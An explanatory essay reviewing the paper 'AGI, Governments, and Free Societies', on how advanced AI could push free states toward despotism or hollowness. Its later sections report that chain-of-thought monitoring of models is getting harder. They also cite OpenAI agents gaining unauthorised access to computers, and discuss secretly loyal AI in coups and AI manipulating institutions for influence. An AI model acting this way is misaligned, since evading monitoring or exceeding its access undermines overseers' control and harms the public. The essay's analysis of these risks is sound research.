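# "AGI, Governments, and Free Societies": How Advanced AI Could Make States Despotic or Hollow

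## The narrow corridor and the question the paper asks

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier, is a 40-page paper about how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change the balance of power between governments and the people they govern. Bullock is a scholar of public administration. Hammond is an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. Krier, who lists no affiliation on the paper, worked on AI policy at Google DeepMind. They posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 14 February 2025 and a revised version on 13 March.

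"AGI, Governments, and Free Societies" argues that advanced AI could give a state so much power to watch and control people that it becomes a "despotic Leviathan", or give private actors so much capability that the state loses its authority and becomes an "absent Leviathan". (Leviathan is Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.) Free societies exist between these two conditions, and the paper argues that staying there will take new, deliberately designed institutions. The paper is a conceptual essay with no experiment or dataset, so its argument depends heavily on a theory borrowed from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics.

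AGI has many definitions. Bullock and colleagues use a scale by Morris and colleagues that grades AI on how well it performs and over how wide a range of tasks, from "No AI" through Emerging, Competent, Expert and Virtuoso to Superhuman. They define AGI as the Expert level, meaning a system that does at least as well as 90% of skilled adults on many different kinds of mental work. The scale measures what a system can do, not whether anyone uses it. Bullock and colleagues warn against confusing capability with deployment, or deployment with economic effects. That warning applies to their own argument too, since AI can't help a despotic government that hasn't adopted it.

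The progress they could point to in early 2025 included a score of 49% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real bugs in software projects. That score is now outdated. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, announced in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and had taken 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The same models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and helped engineers finish software migrations that were otherwise infeasible.

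### The theory in *The Narrow Corridor*

Acemoglu and Robinson set out their theory in a 2019 book, *The Narrow Corridor*. They place each country as a point on a plane. The horizontal axis is the power of society, meaning people's ability to organise and act together through votes, strikes, protests or associations. The vertical axis is the power of the state, meaning its ability to collect taxes, enforce law and deliver services. A country's history is a path across the plane. The corridor is a band along the diagonal, where the two powers roughly match, and they argue that liberty lasts only inside it. Liberty requires a capable state, but it also "needs a mobilized society that participates in politics", according to a passage from the book quoted in UChicago News' *New book examines why liberty blossoms in some states*.

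Acemoglu and Robinson sort states into four types. A Despotic Leviathan, such as China's, sits above the corridor and dominates its society. An Absent Leviathan sits below it and barely functions as a state. People there may still be unfree, because custom can restrict them as much as police can, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the "cage of norms". A Shackled Leviathan sits inside the corridor and is a capable state that an organised society holds in check. A Paper Leviathan, such as Colombia's or Argentina's, has a constitution, ministries and elections but can't make them effective.

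Countries stay in the corridor when the government and its citizens both keep gaining power. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place. When the government gains new powers, citizens organise to restrain it, and their new demands lead the government to build more capacity. In Britain, for example, both sides grew stronger during the 1830s. Parliament had created a permanent London police force in 1829, and in 1834 it put poor relief under a national commission. Mass campaigning won the Reform Act of 1832, which widened the vote, and by 1838 the Chartists were demanding the vote for all men.

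The corridor also widens as state and society both grow stronger. A country where both are strong can therefore stay in the corridor despite an imbalance, in either direction, that could push it out if both were weak.

### How competition leads to different kinds of state

Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, turned this story into a formal model, and it is more precise than the book about what a shock does. The model has two players, an elite that controls the state and a society. Call society's capacity *x* and the state's capacity *s*, each between 0 and 1. Both capacities decay at a rate δ unless their owners keep investing. At every moment the two players fight over the whole income of the economy, and the elite win if

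*s* ≥ *x* + σ

where σ is a random number centred on zero. Greater capacity improves the odds without guaranteeing anything.

How much each player invests depends on how far a little extra capacity would shift those odds. The model writes this as *h*(*x* − *s*), which is largest when the two sides are level and shrinks as the gap between them grows. It works like campaigning in an election: extra effort can swing a close race and is wasted in a landslide. Society's capacity then changes at the rate

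*ẋ* = max{ (*c*′ₓ)⁻¹( *h*(*x* − *s*) − max{γₓ − *x*, 0} ), 0 } − δ

The innermost part of the equation is the payoff *h*(*x* − *s*) minus a penalty that applies only while society's capacity is below a threshold γₓ. The penalty is there because a country's first tax office or first trade union takes more effort to build than its tenth. The function (*c*′ₓ)⁻¹, which comes from the cost of investing, converts the result into an amount of investment, with a minimum of zero. Subtracting decay from that investment gives the change in society's capacity. The state's capacity follows the same rule with the two sides swapped and the elite's own costs.

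Acemoglu and Robinson prove that this system has three stable resting points. In the inclusive state, the book's Shackled Leviathan, both capacities reach 1. In the despotic state, society's capacity is zero and the state's stops somewhere short of 1, because a ruler without a rival has little reason to keep building. The weak state is the reverse, with an organised society and no state capacity. The Paper Leviathan has no resting point of its own. They argue that fairly small differences in the state's initial strength sent Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro in different directions.

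Suppose, using invented numbers, that the payoff falls in a straight line from 1 when the sides are level to 0 when the gap is 1, and that a side needs a payoff above 0.5 to outgrow decay. Suppose also that a side with capacity below 0.3 faces a surcharge equal to the shortfall. A side with capacity above 0.3 then keeps growing as long as the gap is under 0.5. A side with a capacity of 0.1 faces a surcharge of 0.2, so it keeps growing only if the gap is under 0.3. The corridor widens as capacity rises because weaker sides can tolerate less imbalance.

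A war or a new technology might add 0.3 to the state's capacity. In a country with society at 0.5 and the state at 0.1, which had been drifting towards a weak state, this boost lifts the state to 0.4. The contest becomes close, and both sides start to grow. In a country with society at 0.3 and the state at 0.6, which had been heading for the inclusive outcome, the same boost widens the gap to 0.6. Society stops investing and withers, and the state eventually settles at 0.5, below its original 0.6.

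Acemoglu and Robinson consider it one of their most important results that the effect of a shock depends on where the country stands when the shock arrives. So if AI strengthens the state, that is not in itself good or bad for liberty. It could move a country with hardly any state into the corridor.

### What the paper keeps and what it drops

Bullock and colleagues narrow their focus to countries that are already free. They keep the two outer types of state, absent and despotic, and place liberty between them. They also keep the idea that state and society develop together through constant contest.

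The paper explains the corridor's narrowness differently from Acemoglu and Robinson, though. In the paper, state and societal actors both keep trying to expand their power, "creating constant pressure to outgrow the corridor". In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, growth on both sides keeps a country inside the corridor and moves it to where the corridor is wider. The paper's explanation leaves out this widening. The omission is substantial because established democracies are at the wide end. If the original theory is right, they have more room than the word "narrow" implies, and AGI would have to push them harder to get them out.

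The paper describes free institutions as a "meta-stable social equilibrium" that depends on contingent historical, social and technological conditions. A metastable system recovers from small disturbances, but a large enough one moves it to a different state, as when a domino standing on its end is knocked over. The inclusive state in the formal model behaves this way. Neither the model nor the paper gives a figure for how large the disturbance would have to be in any real country.

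The paper adds technology as an external shock and offers three precedents. The printing press, together with a growing merchant class, made administrative record-keeping possible and helped rulers centralise. Bullock and colleagues note the paradox that, after Europe's wars of religion, this centralisation created the conditions for constitutional limits on power, such as those of England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Industrialisation, the second precedent, strengthened society relative to the state. They cite Van Noort's argument that manufacturing employment makes mass mobilisation more likely and harder to suppress, and they read social insurance and formal collective bargaining as how democracies adapted. The third precedent is the internet, to which they attribute the Arab Spring and the rise of populism in Western democracies.

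These precedents support the claim that technology can shift the balance and that institutions sometimes catch up, but they are a weaker guide to what AGI will do. The three technologies pushed in different directions, and we know which adaptations worked only because we are looking back. Van Noort's mechanism also gives less reason for optimism about AGI, because it depends on employers needing large numbers of workers, and AGI might remove that need.

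AGI is also not entirely an outside shock. Governments fund, buy and regulate AI, and citizens and companies fight over all three, so part of the shock comes from the contest it is supposed to disturb. Its effect also depends on whether it gives the state a one-off jump in power or makes that power permanently easier to build. A one-off jump moves a country's position on the plane, while a lasting change moves the edges of the corridor, which could leave a country outside without its having moved. The paper doesn't distinguish between these possibilities when it discusses shifts in the balance of power.

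### Can anyone measure the corridor?

The argument that states could fall out of the corridor would be easier to test if we knew where the corridor's boundaries were. The book doesn't plot the paths of actual countries. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (July 2026), Songhori tried to plot them by having four language models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, score twelve countries decade by decade up to 2020, at a total cost of about $15. For each decade, a model first listed the events and trends that had affected state or society. It then used a fixed rubric to score the power of each from 0 to 10, with its earlier scores for that country in view.

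These are some of the end points from one of the models, Claude Opus 4.8:

| Country | Type Songhori expected | Society | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Shackled | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Zambia | Paper | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Lebanon | Paper | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Somalia | Absent | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| DR Congo | Absent | 3.2 | 3.2 |

India lands in the corridor, as expected. Zambia does too, which was unexpected, but Songhori finds the placement defensible given the country's peaceful transfers of power since 1991. Lebanon and Somalia come out close together despite their different labels, because a Paper Leviathan differs from an Absent one in its legal forms, and the plane has no axis for those. Congo's two scores are equal, which by the study's own reading rule would put it in the corridor, but Songhori classes it as Absent because both scores are low. That is surely right, but it means that balance alone doesn't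 define the corridor, and somebody still has to decide how low a country's scores can be before it falls outside.

Songhori checked the scores against Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a large project in which experts rate countries' political systems. The rankings of society's power over time agreed well for China (a correlation of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), France (0.87), Chile (0.74) and the United Kingdom (0.70). Long-run trends inflate such correlations, so Songhori also applied the harder test of comparing changes from one decade to the next. Agreement on society's power fell to 0.66 for China and 0.40 for France. Agreement on the state's power fell close to zero for the countries with the longest records (0.04 for France, 0.07 for the United Kingdom and 0.15 for the United States). It was higher for a few countries, including India (0.54), while Lebanon's correlation was negative.

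The poor result for the state is partly due to the V-Dem measure Songhori used, which records control over territory. Most established states have scored near its ceiling since the nineteenth century, so it hardly moves. The good results also deserve some suspicion, because V-Dem's ratings are almost certainly in the models' training data, as Songhori acknowledges, and *The Narrow Corridor* evidently is too. The scoring prompt names the book, and the sample output for Britain in the 1830s includes the remark that Acemoglu and Robinson treat the period as movement within the corridor. Some of the agreement between the model and the book about Britain is therefore recall.

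The scores have the least support as measures of how a state's power changes over a few years, which is what matters most to the argument about AGI. Nobody could use them today to show that AI had moved a country towards either wall of the corridor.

### An objection to the theory itself

In his review, *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, the economist Avinash Dixit (2021) admired the book's "huge theme" and historical sweep but objected that "state" and "society" are each too coarse. Both contain groups that compete and form alliances, within and across the two categories, and he wanted the book to examine those interactions. He also wanted it to address cases that count against its thesis. Singapore is an obvious candidate, because its state is highly capable although its society has limited power to restrain it. The formal model would predict that rulers in that position lose interest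 in building capacity.

Acemoglu and Robinson answered another critic, the political scientist Sheri Berman, in their *Response to Sheri Berman's Review of The Narrow Corridor* (2020). They do not appear to have published a reply to Dixit, and their formal article, published the year after his review, still treats the elite and society each as a single player.

Dixit's complaint about the categories is a more serious problem for the AGI paper than for the book. A company that owns a frontier AI system is a private actor, so its strength counts as part of society's strength on this plane. Yet the company may sell that system to the police, or use it against its own customers and workers. Whether its growth helps citizens restrain the state depends on whose side it takes, which the plane's two axes don't show.

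## Two ways out of the corridor: the despotic and the absent Leviathan

The warning about a despotic state in "AGI, Governments, and Free Societies" depends on the state gaining more from AGI than the citizens who restrain it, while the warning about an absent state depends on private actors gaining more than the state. Bullock and colleagues don't set out either argument step by step, so the numbered versions here are reconstructions.

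### The argument for a despotic state

1. The cost of human labour has limited how closely a state can watch people and how consistently it can punish them.
2. AGI removes most of that cost.
3. Courts, legislatures, the press and voters don't become better at restraining the state at the same pace.
4. A state that outgrows those restraints leaves the corridor on the despotic side.

The conclusion is that AGI could make a free country despotic, possibly without any new repressive law.

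The need for labour has certainly limited state surveillance. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff in 1989 to watch about 16 million people. Bullock and colleagues give the example of security cameras. Police usually look at footage after someone has reported a crime, because watching every feed live would take too many people. An AI model that understands video could watch all the feeds all the time. Bullock and colleagues expect cheaper monitoring to bring stricter enforcement of existing rules and closer tracking of things governments used to leave alone.

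"AGI, Governments, and Free Societies" borrows the term "legibility" from James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* to describe how far a government can see, record and measure its society. A government can regulate only what it can measure, which is why states keep registers of births and deaths and require companies to file accounts. A recent example in the paper is the shift from cash to electronic payments, which made much more economic activity visible and helped suppress black markets in countries such as India.

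Many of these ideas appeared earlier in Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* essays (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). The second essay cites a study of the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905 by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. They used differences in when railways and telegraph lines reached each part of the country to show that the bureaucracy grew as politicians became better able to monitor distant officials. This supports the link between easier monitoring and a bigger state. But the politicians were monitoring the government's own staff, and a bigger state isn't necessarily despotic.

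Bullock and colleagues also worry about "perfect enforcement", in which the state detects and punishes every breach of a rule. Legislators often write rules more strictly than they want officials to apply them. If software punished every breach, a rule that people tolerate today could become oppressive without any change to its wording. They see only one benefit, which is that strict enforcement would expose outdated laws and create pressure to reform them.

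"AGI, Governments, and Free Societies" gives the example of the 2022 recall of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which let cars roll slowly through stop signs. The paper attributes this to training on human driving, but Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US road safety regulator, shows that Tesla programmed it deliberately. The report describes a "rolling stop" function added in a software update in October 2020. It worked only if the setting was on, the car was approaching an all-way stop at under 5.6 mph, visibility was good, no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists were nearby, and every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

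Bullock and colleagues write that self-driving technology makes every rolling stop visible to regulators, but the regulator didn't catch these 53,822 cars one stop at a time. It met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop function, and Tesla then decided to disable it in every affected car through another software update. The function had existed for 15 months by then, so enforcement wasn't immediate. Even so, a state that can get manufacturers to build a rule into their machines has more complete control than perfect enforcement would give it, because it doesn't need to watch or punish anyone.

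The weakest step in the argument is the claim that restraints on the state will fall behind. Acemoglu and Robinson's Red Queen effect predicts the opposite, since a stronger state gives citizens a reason to organise against it. Bullock and colleagues offer no evidence about how fast either side will move. They could argue that surveillance prevents citizens from organising, by letting a government find organisers before they have a following. Hammond's second essay gives the example of China, whose leaders studied the Arab Spring, invested more in internet surveillance and headed off a similar movement. But China had no independent courts or competitive elections to begin with, so its experience is weak evidence about democracies.

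### The argument for an absent state

1. A state keeps its authority only if it can match the people and organisations it governs, well enough to tax them, settle their disputes and protect them from one another.
2. AGI reaches private actors sooner than it reaches government agencies.
3. Agencies don't catch up before people have turned to private alternatives.

The conclusion is that a state could lose its authority without anyone having overthrown it.

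Here AI makes society harder for the state to see. Bullock and colleagues expect people to use it to hide what they do, through intricate financial structures, new ways to communicate or invented identities. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could also generate more activity than any government agency could follow. The paper calls the contest between hiding and seeing a "legibility arms race". Electronic payments, for example, exposed much of the cash economy, but Bitcoin gave money launderers a new option. Anyone can read its record of transactions, but the record doesn't include names. The paper doesn't mention that this record is also permanent, which helps investigators because future tools might identify people whom today's tools can't.

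AGI could also give people new ways to coordinate. Organisations built around hundreds or thousands of AI agents might outcompete traditional hierarchies. Agents could also make deals that are too much trouble for people to negotiate. Suppose a factory's noise disturbs 5,000 households. The households could in principle pay the factory to be quieter, or the factory could pay them to put up with the noise, but negotiating with so many people is impractical, so the government sets a noise limit. If every household had an agent that could bargain for it at almost no cost, the limit might be unnecessary. Economists call such deals Coasean bargains, after Ronald Coase. They would reduce what the state has to do, which is different from the state failing at it.

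There is some evidence that agencies are slow to use AI. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation of a model that identified fake firms for a tax department. Even after inspectors had confirmed that the firms did not exist, the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the results, a problem that a more capable model would not have fixed.

The claim that agencies never catch up is harder to support. In the third Foundation for American Innovation essay, Hammond imagines the 2030s in a United States whose government has barely adapted. AI accountants make taxes too complicated to audit, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and neighbourhoods build private surveillance networks from drones and doorbell cameras. Hammond's precedent is ride-hailing; he writes that in cities such as New York, taxis went from about 90% of trips to about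 10% in five years, and private platforms took over much of the governing that a public commission had done. But New York regained a good deal of control in 2018 by capping the number of ride-hailing vehicles and setting minimum pay for their drivers.

### Hammond's x-ray glasses

Hammond's first essay, from the Foundation for American Innovation, suggests how a weak state could turn into a despotic one. It asks readers to imagine that everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that can see through walls and clothes, and work on old photographs too. People could stop caring about privacy, or they could protect themselves with lead underwear and impenetrable walls. Or the state could ban the glasses and build an "x-ray Leviathan" to inspect everyone's eyewear. A voluntary agreement not to use the glasses wouldn't last, because each person would gain by breaking it.

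In this story the threat comes from private individuals, and the despotic state is a response to it. Hammond compares this response to the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the US government introduced security measures that remained after the fear had faded. In the second essay, he expected "a net weakening of liberal governments relative to the rest of society", because AI spreads much faster through the private sector and constitutional rights limit what governments can do with it. He thought that governments would then be tempted to clamp down. The joint paper drops this prediction and presents the despotic and absent states as separate risks, without suggesting that one leads to the other.

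Everyone owns a pair of the glasses, whereas most people reach the most capable AI models through a few companies, which can refuse requests and keep records. A government could control much of the public's use of AI through those companies without inspecting every user. Models that anyone can download weaken that control.

### Which side gains faster

Take a free country where the state and society each have 8 points of power. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the country stays in the corridor as long as the gap between the two sides is no more than a quarter of the weaker side's score. This rule makes the corridor widen as both sides grow. AGI then adds to both scores:

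| State gains | Society gains | State | Society | Gap | Largest safe gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 2.25 | Despotic |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 2.25 | Absent |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 2.5 | Still free |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 3 | Still free |

The direction in which a country leaves the corridor depends on whether the state or society gains more, and a moderate imbalance does no harm. Timing also matters. If both will eventually gain 4 points but the state gains them first, the state scores 12 and society 8 in the meantime, a gap of 4 when the largest safe gap is 2. In Acemoglu and Robinson's formal model, a side that is too far behind stops investing, so society might never gain its 4 points.

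Bullock and colleagues don't estimate which side will gain faster, so a much stronger state and a much weaker one would each seem to confirm one of their warnings. Hammond's 2023 prediction was more useful because events could prove it wrong.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A legal dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic bears on both arguments. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to let it use Claude, the company's AI model, "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, and it argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law "was not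 written to address". This second reason matches the despotic argument's claim that restraints fall behind. If the law is out of date, permission for all lawful uses includes surveillance that legislators never considered.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

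The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The California court, however, had found that Anthropic has no backdoor access to its models once they are running in a national security system.

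Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (AP, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Hammond's think tank filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

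In this case, a government punished a company that wouldn't permit certain kinds of surveillance, and one court ruled against the government. But even a complete victory for Anthropic would do little for the people the government might watch. The California court accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the concerns Anthropic had. Anthropic's restrictions were also only contract terms, which it had no technical means of enforcing, and it couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

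The case also shows a state that depends on private companies. Hegseth objected to a supplier having "any veto power" over his department, and there is a democratic argument for his position, since voters choose the government but not Anthropic's managers. The dependence was plain by April. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the administration was then moving to deploy Anthropic's new Mythos model across the federal government while the Pentagon argued in court that the company was a risk.

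### Problems with having only two categories

A single AI company can both restrain and strengthen the state. Anthropic restrained it by refusing the Pentagon's clause and strengthened it by supplying Claude to defence and intelligence agencies. Companies can also restrict freedom themselves. Hammond's second essay argues that because American constitutional rights bind the government, the most intrusive monitoring will tend to move to private organisations. For instance, US law bans most employers from using lie detector tests, but the ban becomes unenforceable if AI can detect lies from a secret recording of an employee's face. A country could then have a weak state and a closely watched population. The joint paper's idea of an absent state doesn't describe that well, because it emphasises disorder and lost authority.

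Hammond's imagined United States of the 2030s is also hard to classify. Inspectors still visit farms and workplaces, and the courts still sit, but agencies can enforce only a small part of their mandates. Bullock and colleagues would call this state absent, but its institutions look more like those of a Paper Leviathan, which exist formally but don't work. The match isn't perfect, because Acemoglu and Robinson's Paper Leviathans govern weak and disorganised societies, while Hammond's private sector is rich and capable. The distinction still matters for spotting the problem early, because a country with regular elections and busy ministries can look healthy for years after its agencies have lost the ability to enforce much.

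Both failures can also happen at once. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024 and got a dedicated government version in March 2025. That year the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. One incident proves little, but it illustrates how a state's power to watch people could grow faster than its power to serve them. People who can afford AI accountants and good disguises might also escape the state's reach, while everyone else faces perfect enforcement.

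### Three rival accounts

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, is about a small group seizing power. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. AI systems that replaced them might be loyal to one leader, openly or secretly. Human labour, a cost in the despotic argument, is also a safeguard on this account. The group could come from a government or an AI company, and could take over a state whose total power hadn't changed. Bullock and colleagues mention AI-assisted coups only once, as an example of harmful coordination.

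*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, is about citizens losing their leverage. It compares AGI to oil. Governments that live on oil revenue often neglect their people because they don't depend on taxing a healthy and educated workforce. If AI did most of the work, many more governments would have the same incentive. In the invented example, the country would leave the corridor if society's score fell from 8 to 5, even if the state's score stayed at 8.

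Bullock and colleagues could have made this argument, since they cite Van Noort on factory work and mobilisation and later say that AI could displace a great many workers, but they never connect the two. They discuss displacement as a parallel to the automation of government work, and don't ask how it would affect citizens' power. This is a serious gap, because displacement could weaken society even under a government that never misuses AI.

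*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI as a separate holder of power, alongside the state and society. This distinction matters most if people lose control of AI systems. Bullock and colleagues warn that such systems might manipulate government institutions to extend their own influence. The state could then score highly for power even though no official was really in charge.

The best defence of "AGI, Governments, and Free Societies" is that all three accounts still end on one side of the corridor or the other. A successful coup leaves a despotic state, and so does a public without leverage. AI systems with power of their own would either weaken the state or take it over. The corridor can describe where free countries may end up without listing every route. That defence is fair, but the routes call for different protections. Strict limits on surveillance do nothing for workers who have lost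 their bargaining power, and more capable government agencies would also be more useful to anyone who seized them in a coup.

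## What happens when AI does the work of government

The balance between state and society also depends on what happens inside the state, where officials apply the law to individual people. Bullock and colleagues ask how AGI would change this work at three levels: single decisions, the structure of agencies, and the ways voters tell a government what to do. They expect large gains at each level, from cheaper and better decisions to more input from citizens. But AI would also replace many officials, who often help restrain the state.

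### Single decisions

Officials have discretion when the rules leave them a choice, such as whether to accept a late form. Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019), in *Artificial discretion as a tool of governance*, used the term "artificial discretion" for AI that takes over some of this judgement. They divided government AI into systems that produce or simplify data, those that support an official's decision, and those that decide alone. Under their framework, AI should decide alone only when a task is clear, repetitive and fairly simple.

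An "artificial bureaucrat", a term from Bullock and Kim (2020), would fill an official's whole role. An AGI policy analyst might send one sub-agent to read the licensing rules, another to check case law and a third to contact outside bodies, then give a human administrator a recommendation to approve or reject. Bullock and colleagues argue that AGI may, by definition, beat officials on scale, cost and quality, so good governance "would essentially demand" widespread automation. But the definition they chose covers only performance. A system at the 90th percentile of skilled adults could still be expensive, and the best specialists would outperform it.

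Bullock and colleagues' main example of the benefits is tax audits. The Earned Income Tax Credit supports low-paid American workers, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits its claimants at a high rate, which especially burdens Black single mothers. Bullock and colleagues attribute this partly to the Automated Correspondence Exam system, software that opens these audits without human involvement. It targets these claims because the returns are simple enough for fixed rules to handle. A more capable system could ignore trivial discrepancies and also audit the complicated returns of rich people, which would spread audits more fairly.

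This example is a problem for the 2019 framework because the IRS automated a simple task, as the framework recommends, and people with simple finances got more scrutiny as a result. Better software would remove the technical reason for the imbalance, but the IRS would still have to choose whom to audit. If it could audit every return at almost no cost, it would come close to the perfect enforcement that Bullock and colleagues fear.

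"AGI, Governments, and Free Societies" raises concerns about the accountability, responsiveness and transparency of AI decisions. An agency can take responsibility for its AI's decisions as it does for its staff's, but nobody can punish an AI system. A caseworker who misreads a rule harms the people in one caseload, whereas a model shared by many agencies could repeat the mistake in all of them at once.

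"AGI, Governments, and Free Societies" gives a more hopeful account of responsiveness, on the grounds that a generally capable system should adapt to new circumstances at least as well as a person. This treats responsiveness as a skill, but in a democracy it also matters whom the system responds to, since a very adaptable system could follow a minister's wishes against the law.

### Reading a model's reasoning

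Bullock and colleagues look to two kinds of research for transparency. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which parts of a neural network produce which outputs. The other studies a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, which an auditor could read. They acknowledged in early 2025 that interpretability was at an early stage and that researchers were still studying how faithfully the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

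The outlook for reading a model's reasoning has since worsened. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. According to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

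In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report two reasons to expect this to continue. Better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some kinds of training can make models better at controlling what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but the researchers conclude that monitoring written reasoning will get harder as models become more intelligent. If they are right, the models best able to do an official's job would also be the hardest to check this way.

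People don't always need to see a model's reasoning to challenge its decision. Nobody can read a human official's thoughts either, yet someone refused a benefit can appeal by showing that the agency had the facts wrong. Monitoring matters more for problems that no single case would reveal, such as a system that has learned to hide its mistakes. Hidden misconduct is a real risk. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to computers at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

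### Agencies with few or no officials

The sociologist Max Weber described an "ideal type" of bureaucracy, meaning a pure form rather than a perfect one. In this form, each office has defined duties and a place in a hierarchy. Trained, full-time officials follow rules that anyone in the job can learn, and they keep written records. Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, focused on how the people inside them can weigh only a few options, with imperfect memory and little time. He called this "bounded rationality".

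Computers had already changed this kind of organisation before modern AI. In 2002, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described a shift from "street-level" bureaucracies, whose officials deal with people directly and decide their cases, to "system-level" ones, in which software makes the routine decisions. For example, a speed camera may send its pictures to software that issues the fines. Discretion then moves to the people who design the software, who decide, for instance, how far over the limit a driver can go before getting a fine. Young and colleagues argued that AI was accelerating the shift.

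Bullock and colleagues imagine two ways AGI could take this further. In one, a single vast AI system runs an agency, copying itself to handle many cases at once and sharing information among the copies. This would avoid many of the human limits Simon described. The other keeps Weber's separate offices but puts an AI agent in each. Bullock and colleagues expect these agents to be faster, more dispassionate and more predictable than people, and better at applying complicated law.

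"AGI, Governments, and Free Societies" presents both designs as improvements and doesn't compare their risks to liberty. Separate offices, with one agent investigating a case, another deciding it and a third hearing the appeal, are less safe than they look if all three agents run on the same model. The agent hearing the appeal would have the same blind spots as the other two, and whoever controls the model would control all three offices.

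Some of the other improvements that "AGI, Governments, and Free Societies" suggests could also weaken restraints on the state. One is that AGI agents in different institutions could share information and cooperate more easily, but barriers between institutions can protect people, for instance by stopping the police from searching tax records freely. Another is that AI would carry out the legislature's wishes more reliably than officials do, but an agency that follows instructions so faithfully would be just as useful to a government that ignored the legislature.

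### Would a few people make all the decisions?

Bullock and colleagues consider centralisation perhaps the most important danger at this level. They argue that if people can control AGI but nobody deliberately creates ways to spread that control, very few people will end up making the decisions.

In a system-level agency, where software decides cases, officials would plausibly have less power to resist a minister. Suppose a minister wants 10,000 caseworkers to apply a benefit rule more harshly. Some of them will stall, leak the plan to a newspaper or refuse. If software applies the rule, the minister needs only the cooperation of the few people who can change the software.

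But control is centralised almost by definition if nothing spreads it, so the argument depends on free countries lacking ways to spread it. They already have some. Legislatures set agencies' budgets and powers, courts can overturn decisions, and local governments run many services themselves. These checks might fail to restrain an automated agency, but the paper doesn't show that they would.

*AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) argues that AI redistributes discretion among levels of government, professions and citizens, and that it can give managers more oversight of their staff and citizens better access to information. But stronger oversight by managers is itself a kind of centralisation, and this argument, too, is conceptual.

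### What US agencies use

The US government's inventory listed just over 1,000 uses of AI when Bullock and colleagues consulted it. Most produced data, simplified it or supported decisions, and they found no agents completing varied and complex tasks on their own. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, and agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). These totals don't show how many of the systems are autonomous agents.

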